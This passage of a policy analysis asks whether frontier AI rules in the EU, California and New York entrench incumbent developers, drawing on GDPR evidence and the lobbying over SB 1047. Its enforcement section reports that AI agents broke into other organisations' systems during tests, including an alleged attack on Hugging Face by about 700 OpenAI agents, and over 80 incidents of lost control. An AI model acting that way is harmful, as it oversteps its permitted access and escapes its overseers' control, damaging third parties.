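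There is also no official public list of the AI models available in the EU. In September 2026, the European Commission declined to say which versions of the leading models were available there, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

### Staying below a threshold

The available estimates do not show developers stopping just short of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's K2.5 are between 42 and 58 per cent of that level. A developer that only wanted to avoid the threshold would have little reason to stop so early, because more computation usually makes a better model. DeepSeek also built V3.2 on a base model that it had trained in 2024, before the duties applied. However, the estimates are too rough to rule out avoidance.

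To an outsider, more efficient training would look the same as avoiding the rules. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then finds a method that needs 60 per cent less. It would train a capable model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Developers do reduce training computation for technical reasons. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because at the time extra training in reasoning brought larger gains than a larger base model. GPT-5 probably still used more than 10^25 FLOP, in which case the reduction did not exempt OpenAI from any European duties.

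The developer's next few models would be more informative, because a developer avoiding the duties would keep stopping at the same level. Sixteen months is too short to see such a pattern.

Staying below the threshold also does not always keep a developer outside the rules. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and it can change the threshold, as Slaughter and May notes. In California, a company that has trained, or begun to train, a single model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), so making its next model smaller would not change its status.

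A company cannot easily get under California's revenue limit by splitting itself up, because affiliates' revenue also counts. The best-known restructuring among the entrants so far was a merger rather than a split, with xAI becoming part of SpaceX.

Delaying revenue looks more attractive on paper. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that ends December just under $500 million avoids the heavier duties for another year. On Rinehart's highest estimate for an ordinary year, that would save about $632,000. If the company could push some sales back by a month and borrow the missing money at 10 per cent a year, the delay would cost 1/120 of the amount delayed, so delaying up to about $76 million would save money overall. However, most developers charge by use or by the month, and accounting rules generally require them to record that income when they provide the service.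 No developer is publicly known to have tried this.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* gives a fuller list of ways to get round the EU Act through "avoision", which means obeying a law's wording while defeating its purpose. A company might try to fall outside the Act's scope, for example by adding a human reviewer so that its product no longer counts as autonomous. It might use an exemption, such as those for open-source software and scientific research. Or it might move into a category with lighter duties, as Chrysler did by designing a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

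The paper is limited to strategies that would make economic sense, and it draws many of its examples from other industries because little avoidance of the AI Act had been documented when the paper appeared in June 2025. It therefore shows what companies could do rather than what they have done. Many of the strategies are better suited to companies that sell AI products than to companies that train frontier models. The research exemption is an important exception, and lawyers were arguing about it within weeks of the first enforcement.

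### Leaving California

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that AI companies and their staff would leave California. OpenAI made this argument in an August 2024 letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in the state, so moving its headquarters would not exempt it. The governor vetoed the bill the next month, so nobody could test the prediction.

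SB 53 is a better test, although it is milder and has applied for only eleven months. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. In October 2025, a month after the governor signed SB 53, OpenAI promised to stay in California. This is weak evidence that the law was tolerable, because the promise was one of several concessions that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained in negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring. His office announced them in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

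Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and X moved from California to Texas. When he announced the move in July 2024, he called a California law on pupils' gender identity the last straw. xAI later joined them and now belongs to a Texan company, which could be miscounted as a frontier developer leaving to avoid AI regulation.

Another response is to stay in the market and sue. At the end of December 2025, xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law is not a safety rule, but the case shows an entrant objecting strongly to disclosure. xAI complained about losing secrets rather than about the hours of paperwork that most compliance estimates count.

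### Funding and new companies in Europe

There is no established estimate of how much investment the AI Act has cost European developers. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2024 reported that private investment in AI rose by 22.1 per cent in the United States between 2022 and 2023 and fell by 14.1 per cent in the EU and Britain together, a raw gap of about 36 percentage points.

The Act can't account for that gap, because it was not yet law and Britain was outside it. The American total also included very large investments in a few companies, especially OpenAI. The United States had more venture capital, larger technology companies and more chips before the EU proposed any AI law, and those advantages became more valuable when the AI boom began.

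A better study would compare AI startups with other software startups in both Europe and America. Suppose, using invented figures, that after the Act funding grew by 20 per cent for European AI startups and 5 per cent for other European software startups, while in America it grew by 60 per cent for AI startups and 10 per cent for other software startups. AI funding growth exceeded that of other software by 15 percentage points in Europe and 50 in America, so the estimated effect of the Act is minus 35 points. This method removes general differences between the two economies, but it would still attribute to the Act anything else that made the AI boom larger in America. The researcher would have to show that, before the Act, AI funding relative to other software funding had moved in parallel in Europe and America.

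Choosing the date would also be difficult, because investors could have reacted to the Commission's proposal in 2021, the political agreement in 2023 or the start of the duties in 2025. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* provides little evidence on the funding of new developers, because it studies the share prices of listed firms.

Two cases suggest that European founders can still raise a lot of money. Mistral raised €1.7 billion a month after the duties began. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, chose Paris as the headquarters for AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Neither case is strong evidence about whether an unknown founder could raise money to build language models. LeCun is one of the most famous AI researchers, and his company does not concentrate on language models.

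### Who has faced enforcement?

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The recipients must therefore include companies other than the four incumbents.

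Most of the requests seem to have been more about copyright than safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the 30-odd companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about protecting their models from theft, giving access to outside evaluators and monitoring use. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, would not name them. She said the Commission had not written to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some.

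Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified two of the recipients as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited Euronews as reporting that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If so, the exemption will probably help large developers most, because they run the most experiments before release.

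These are still early steps. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and a spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could restrict or recall one, according to Cornelißen. It had announced no fine under the model rules by early December. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism that enforcement was too slow and short of resources. (His newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.)

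California's most important case does not appear to rest on SB 53. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Attorney General Rob Bonta also opened an investigation that month into a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said he was also looking very closely at Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

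On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and does not mention SB 53. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

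One possible reason for using older laws is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in that exposed five customer datasets may not qualify. The older laws apply to businesses of any size, so a developer below SB 53's revenue threshold could face the same kind of suit.

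The financial penalties would probably be small for OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court found 10,000 violations by each, the total would be $50 million, less than half a day of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. An order to give up profits or change how it tests models could cost far more. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026) that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified.

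### Costs or entrenchment?

The clearest cases of rules having an effect, such as Meta's licences, Anthropic's watermark and the investigations of OpenAI, all involve burdens on incumbents. These burdens favour entrenchment only if they fall more heavily on entrants, and most of the cases arose under privacy, transparency or consumer law. For now, enforcement may help entrants a little, because it takes up incumbents' time and damages their reputations. But regulators have concentrated on the companies with the most serious known incidents, so we can't conclude that they would spare an entrant with a similar record.

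Tencent's licence fits the entrenchment claim better, because a challenger kept its model out of the EU while the leading incumbents sold theirs there. But this is only one case, and Tencent gives no reason in the licence. The licence also excludes South Korea and Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The California suit could produce stronger evidence. A court could order OpenAI to isolate its experiments from the internet and monitor them constantly, which OpenAI can afford to do. If regulators then expect the same of every frontier developer, entrants will face an engineering cost that published estimates of compliance costs omit, and some may train smaller models or sell elsewhere.

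## Have similar rules entrenched incumbents in other industries?

Some similar rules have helped incumbents, at least for a time. The best-measured case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect, use and store personal data. Just after it took effect, Google and Facebook gained market share among the companies that supply websites with technology, and developers launched about half as many new mobile apps as before. But most of the rise in concentration disappeared within months, and the law raised the average firm's running costs by less than 1 per cent. French labour laws that apply only to firms above a certain size favoured small firms instead.

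The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### How websites chose their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors to place adverts, count visitors or host videos. These vendors often receive data about each visitor, so under the GDPR every vendor is a legal risk for the website. To see how websites reacted to the law, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site used.

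One week after enforcement began, the number of links between websites and vendors had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent, enough to take a Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 2,000 to 2,340. Three-quarters of the fall in links happened within two days of the deadline, so other explanations are unlikely. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for the rise in concentration. The rise did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so websites, rather than their visitors, seem to have dropped small vendors.

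By the end of 2018, links and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising. Advertising links had fallen by 24 per cent and concentration had risen by 25.3 per cent in the first week, and at the end of the year links were still 6 per cent below their old level and concentration 6.3 per cent above it. Entrenchment has to last, so advertising is the only part of this market where the GDPR may have caused it. Seven months is a short period to judge by, however.

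The recovery is also hard to interpret. Websites may have gone back to small vendors because the sites that had kept them went unpunished. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, so the old level could still be lower than what it would have reached without the law. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the one-week results because they had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison.

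When the French regulator did start issuing fines, it fined Google €100 million, Amazon €35 million and the newspaper site Le Figaro €50,000. Google paid one of the largest penalties under a law that had at first increased its market share.

Sites with only a few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the fines depend on worldwide revenue, however little of it comes from Europe. The AI Act's fines also depend on worldwide revenue, so they could have a similar effect.

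### Apps that closed and apps that never appeared

The strongest evidence that the GDPR kept newcomers out comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 and estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut new app entry by 47.2 per cent.

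Their model explains why losing new apps matters more than losing old ones. Before building an app, a developer predicts its revenue:

*r* = *ρ* + *ε*

Here *ρ* is the revenue the app would actually earn and *ε* is the error in the prediction. The developer goes ahead if *r* exceeds the development cost, *C*₀. The GDPR raises that cost to *C*₁ and lowers revenue by Δ, so the developer then goes ahead only if *r* − Δ exceeds *C*₁. The owner of an existing app already knows *ρ*, and closes the app only if the remaining revenue would not cover the cost of making it compliant.

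The apps that closed were therefore mostly ones that few people used. The apps that never appeared were ones their developers expected to do poorly, and such forecasts are often wrong. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 per cent, almost as much as the total number of new apps. If developers had been good at predicting success, the law would have kept out mainly apps that were going to fail.

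Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Among developers who relied on adverts, 38 per cent reported lower revenue. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it probably understates the harm.

The study's comparison is weak because the GDPR applied to nearly every app that Europeans could download, which made unaffected apps hard to find. The estimates therefore rest largely on changes over time. Entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which makes a change in Google's policies an unlikely cause but does not rule out a general slump in app development. Entry began to fall before May 2018, which could reflect either developers preparing for the law or such a slump. The true effect on entry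 could be well below 47 per cent and still be large.

The study also doesn't show that the leading apps profited. They faced fewer new rivals, but they had to comply too, and many depended on the same adverts. Janßen and colleagues estimate that total app use, and with it revenue, would end up 30.6 per cent lower in the long run, so an incumbent could have a more secure position and still earn less.

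### Higher costs and lower profits

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measured the GDPR's effect on ordinary firms, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. It compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the US. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 25.7 per cent less data than the American ones and using 15.4 per cent less computation.

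To convert these changes into money, the researchers treated the law as a tax on data. A firm that had paid a price *p* to store a unit of data now behaved as if it paid (1 + *λ*)*p*. The average *λ* was 22.4 per cent, but it was 28.6 per cent for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14 per cent for the largest fifth.

Data is only a small part of most firms' costs, however. For software firms, *λ* averaged 28.1 per cent, but they spent much more on computation than on storing data, so their combined cost of the two rose by only 5.32 per cent. That combined cost was about 11.8 per cent of their total spending, so their total running costs rose by about 0.62 per cent. Total running costs rose by 0.16 per cent in services and 0.08 per cent in manufacturing. If the difference between small and large firms carried through in proportion, a small software firm's costs would have risen by about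 0.8 per cent and a large one's by about 0.4 per cent, a gap that would cause few firms to fail.

These results are compatible with a mass closure of apps. Demirer and colleagues estimated costs only for firms that used the cloud both before and after the law, so they excluded any that closed. They also left out fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer, which burden small firms most.

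*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) examined profits instead, using data on 276,638 companies outside the EU that held patents. It compared companies in industries that sold a lot to European consumers with those in industries that sold little, before and after 2018. In information and communications technology, profits fell by 2.1 per cent at the more exposed companies, while sales did not change. One-off expenses rose but ordinary operating expenses did not, which suggests that most of the cost came from setting up new systems. Across all industries, the paper found no significant effect on profits.

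The fall in profits began in 2017, before enforcement, and was no longer statistically significant from 2019. That may mean the cost was temporary, but only about 5 per cent of the observations come from 2019, so a continuing effect would have been harder to detect. The loss was larger for small companies than for large ones when Frey and Presidente measured size by employees or assets, but not by sales. They also warn that their database contains too few small companies and that they cannot be sure the GDPR caused the change. An earlier version, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported that profits had fallen by 8 per cent and sales by 2 per cent, but the published article replaced those figures with much smaller ones.

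### When the rules exempt small firms

The GDPR applies to firms of any size, whereas many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this threshold costs. It models how large firms would be without the threshold and finds that the laws had the same effect as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Workers lost the most and large firms lost less. Small firms gained because they paid none of the cost and could hire workers whom the laws had made more expensive for their larger competitors.

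Protecting small firms this way cost the country an estimated 3.4 per cent of GDP, partly because productive firms stayed small to avoid the laws. The loss would have been 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

Other economists think the threshold matters much less. In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys estimated that a firm crossing it faces a one-off cost of about one average annual salary, plus a payroll tax of 0.04 per cent. For a firm with 50 employees, the total over ten years is about 2.4 per cent of one year's wages, compared with 23 per cent for a 2.3 per cent tax.

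Some of the clustering below 50 employees may reflect under-reporting rather than firms' true size. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that a significant proportion of firms deliberately declared too few staff. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* reports that the peak at 49 appears in the figures employers give the tax authorities but not in social security records of individual workers. Researchers who look for AI models just below a compute threshold should be equally careful with developers' own figures. Revenue, which California and New York use in deciding which developers face heavier duties, is harder to misstate because auditors examine it.

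American evidence on how compliance costs vary with firm size depends on which rules are counted. A study published by the National Association of Manufacturers (2023), a lobby group, estimated that federal regulation costs manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff $50,100 per employee, compared with $24,800 for those with 100 or more. Environmental rules account for the whole difference. Without them, the cost is $9,400 per employee at the small firms and $12,300 at the large ones.

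*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance, across the whole economy. It rates 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, and combines those ratings with official data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.34 per cent on the paper's narrowest definition.

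Firms with about 500 employees spent the largest share of wages on compliance, 47 per cent higher than the share at the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. The largest firms' share was therefore about 25 per cent higher than the smallest firms'. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise up to 500 employees to exemptions for small firms, and the fall beyond that to fixed costs, which large firms can spread over more staff. They found no sign that inspectors treated firms differently by size. Their figures omit the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which is likely to matter most to a new company.

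They also cite older studies with more worrying results for entrants. One found that air-quality rules greatly reduced the number of new factories in New York State in the 1980s, and another found that drug regulation badly hurt small pharmaceutical companies. Drug regulation is closer to the licence Altman proposed in 2023 than to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a company can't sell a new drug without approval.

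### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

The GDPR harmed small competitors most where several conditions held at once. The table compares those conditions with the ones under the main frontier AI rules.

| Condition | GDPR | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full duties cover small, new companies | Yes | No, unless affiliates take revenue above $500 million | Yes, if their model counts as a systemic risk |
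| Compliance costs a lot compared with entry | Yes for many apps | No | No for most; possibly for a low-budget developer |
| The rule restricts something newcomers depend on | Yes, personal data and targeted adverts | No | Perhaps, through copyright duties |
| Customers take a legal risk when they choose a supplier | Yes | No | Possibly, if they make high-risk products |
| Companies can't be sure what compliance requires | Yes | Partly | Partly, though the Code of Practice gives detail |
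| It is hard to predict which newcomers will succeed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt firms by size where they can, and California and New York have done that for their heaviest duties. The French and American evidence suggests that such exemptions help small firms, but that the burden then falls hardest on firms that have just outgrown them. In AI, that would be an independent developer with sales slightly above $500 million. Europe's systemic-risk duties are closer to the GDPR because they ignore revenue, although their compute threshold still excludes most companies that build models.

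Entry costs differ even more. Google's share of the app market was worth about $42.8 billion in 2016, when its store held about 2.1 million apps. The average app therefore brought in roughly $20,000, and most must have earned far less. A $10,000 legal bill would have taken half the average app's revenue. By contrast, the $1.11 million compliance cost calculated earlier for SB 53 is about 0.5 per cent of the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research and training compute in a year, and about 0.003 per cent of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre.

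Compliance could become much more expensive if safety duties grow with what models can do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs more testing and better protection from theft than one that couldn't. The leading developer would face these costs first, and followers could learn from its methods. But two developers with equally capable models would face similar costs, so the one with fewer customers would spend a larger share of its revenue. Neither state law currently requires any specific test, so the risk comes from future amendments and from what regulators or courts come to expect.

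The GDPR also took away something small companies needed, which raised their costs and reduced their revenue at once. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research finding that advertising restrictions increased concentration in the cigarette and alcohol markets, presumably because unknown brands need adverts more than famous ones do. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a ban on publishing model weights, which is how entrants such as DeepSeek and Moonshot won users, but no rule in force contains one. Limits on distillation take away a cheap way to catch up, but they come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own terms and safeguards.

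Rules can also entrench incumbents by making customers wary of small vendors. Websites dropped small vendors to reduce their own legal risk, so even a vendor that complied could lose business to Google. A European company that makes a high-risk product, such as software for assessing students, needs information from the developer of the model inside it. If the company's lawyers trust only documents from well-known developers, an entrant could lose the sale even if its compliance costs were low. Estimates of developers' compliance costs would not include these lost sales. The effect would appear in European customers' choice of models, especially if makers of high-risk products moved to incumbents while other customers did not.

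Websites changed suppliers within days of the GDPR's deadline, and app entry and profits began to fall before it. Nothing similar has happened around the dates of the frontier AI rules. Moonshot came closer to the leaders after Europe's duties began, and Mistral and Amazon both released their largest models after enforcement started. This counts against a sudden shock like the one in the app market. It is weaker evidence about companies that don't exist yet, because an app developer can abandon a project quickly, while a founder who can't raise money for a frontier model in 2026 might not have released one until 2028.

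## How did developers divide over the main bills and codes?

Most of the incumbents opposed California's SB 1047, the strictest of the main American bills on frontier safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wrote letters against it in 2024. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, got some of the changes it wanted, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned an entrant, was the bill's most prominent supporter in the industry. Developers were more willing to accept the milder rules of 2025, although Meta refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice.

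The simplest theory of regulatory capture predicts roughly the opposite, that incumbents will back strict rules to shut out rivals. But the companies were mostly arguing from forecasts of the rules' effects, because the only binding frontier safety duty in force during the debate over SB 1047 was the American reporting order.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any version of such a model that was fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds starting in 2027, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

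The bill required a developer to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The bill banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would not have needed a licence, because they would have judged the risk themselves, but the attorney general could have sued if they judged it badly.

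Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. At least one change during the bill's passage made it stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed that audits start in 2028, but the final text started them in 2026.

Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For Grok 4's estimated $490 million training run, the maximum fines would be about $49 million and $147 million. A court could also award damages, which the bill did not cap.

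Parts of the bill were favorable to newcomers. It provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to widen access to computing power. It also reserved one of the nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models for the open-source community and barred anyone with a financial interest in a regulated company from serving on it.

### The amendments Anthropic wanted

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It wanted each company to choose the content of its own safety protocol. Under its proposal, the state would act before any harm only if a company had no protocol, failed to follow it, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, courts would consider how good the protocol was when deciding who was liable.

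Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and staff had found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company said a state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong things.

The table compares some of the requests with SB 1047 as passed and with SB 53, which California enacted a year later.

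| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but the new board and an existing agency took over some powers | No such regulator |
| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Removed | None |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | None |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
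| Protect only employees as whistleblowers, not contractors | Contractors protected too | Contractors not protected |
| Let companies choose what their safety plans contain | Partly; plans had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes, within a list of topics |

SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic's letter requested than SB 1047 was. This doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the changes, because many other companies and trade groups had made similar objections, and an expert report commissioned by the governor also shaped SB 53. If Anthropic did cause them, most of the changes it requested made the law cheaper to comply with for entrants as well as for itself.

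The pricing rule may be an exception. Anthropic asked legislators to remove it, saying it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and could have unintended effects on the market. That is a fair objection to including it in a safety bill, but uniform prices might have helped small developers, since large customers can usually negotiate discounts on computing power that small ones can't. The record contains few other cases of an incumbent asking legislators to remove a provision that might have favoured its challengers.

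In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but was not certain. Its remaining worries included the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred. Anthropic never wrote that it supported the bill or asked the governor to sign it, though people often describe this letter as an endorsement.

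Anthropic also wrote that the bill would affect companies like itself while largely exempting smaller ones, and that the burden was feasible. It noted that some companies still had no safety protocol, and wanted the law to spread its own approach across the industry. Anthropic was already paying for much of what the bill required, and under the theory of raising rivals' costs, a company in that position would be expected to support the rule. But the companies furthest behind were large ones. Google and OpenAI had published safety protocols by the time Anthropic wrote, whereas Meta and xAI did not publish theirs until February 2025.

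### The case against the bill

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day. OpenAI argued that frontier models raise national security questions, which federal agencies are better placed to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected to state bodies overseeing safety protocols, but not to the protocols themselves.

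Altman had asked Congress for a federal licensing agency in May 2023, so a preference for federal rules was not new, but OpenAI was now asking for weaker ones. The letter supported three federal bills. It described one as backing the US AI Safety Institute, one as widening access to research computing, and one as funding education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model before release.

Meta had written to Wiener in June, complaining that the bill required compliance with testing standards that did not exist and placed unrealistic duties on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The bill was difficult for Meta because the company publishes its models' weights and can't control what other people do with them. The final text eased this a little by requiring a developer to be able to shut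 down only the copies it controlled, but the developer could still have been liable for harm done with copies that others had modified.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that Google warned that California could become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and that Microsoft also sent legislators a long letter. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this. The draft made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, but legislators later removed that provision.

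Investors made the entrenchment argument most directly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on 2 August that the bill would increase concentration and benefit big technology companies, because large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups depend on expensive outside counsel. It claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, which does not show that they spent that much on one model.

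The firm also misapplied one of the thresholds. It counted three models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) as above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would soon triple. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The threshold for a new model was 10^26 operations, which none of the three had reached. Even so, the firm was right that rising compute would bring more developers under the bill.

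Two groups that speak for much of the industry also said the bill would hurt small competitors. Chamber of Progress (2024), a trade group that Google and Amazon help to fund, had said as early as March that the bill would limit competition. The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), spoke for the investors behind California's startups. More than 4,200 of those startups had raised money for AI since 2020, but very few could have spent $100 million on a single training run.

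The argument also came from groups with no dominant position in AI to protect, so it cannot be dismissed as a cover for large companies. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that AI was already consolidating in a few large companies and that the bill would add to this. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all distribute or support open software, said they shared the bill's goals but feared for the open-source community. The danger they described was less the paperwork than that Meta and others might stop publishing model weights. A startup that relied on those weights could then have lost its cheapest way to enter the market, even if the bill did not apply to it.

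Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The governor vetoed the bill, and DeepSeek overtook the best American open-weight models four months later. If the bill had become law, people could easily have blamed it for DeepSeek's lead.

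### Supporters and the veto

Musk wrote on 26 August 2024 that the decision was tough but that California "should probably pass" the bill, Fortune (2024) reported. His support counts somewhat against the claim that such rules protect incumbents. xAI was then working towards Grok-3, which probably crossed the bill's compute threshold, so xAI might have been the first developer to bear the full duties. However, Musk was not a typical newcomer, and he was in a public dispute with OpenAI.

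Some staff disagreed with their employers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement of support. They argued that frontier companies could feasibly test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. The signatories included xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, and Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Former employees have less to lose by contradicting a company, so the total is weak evidence of how common the view was among current staff.

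Trade groups had opposed the bill from the start. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wrote against it on 26 March, five months before OpenAI did. After the legislature passed the bill, CalChamber (2024) joined groups including the NVCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, in asking for a veto. They argued that the bill would hurt startups and academics, who would lose access to the best models if large developers stopped publishing them. Another coalition made a similar request, announced in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

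Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

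Newsom worried that the bill would curtail innovation but did not say it would protect incumbents. His main objection was that it left out small and cheap models, and covering those would have imposed its duties on more entrants.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that legislators had narrowed it further to meet objections. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

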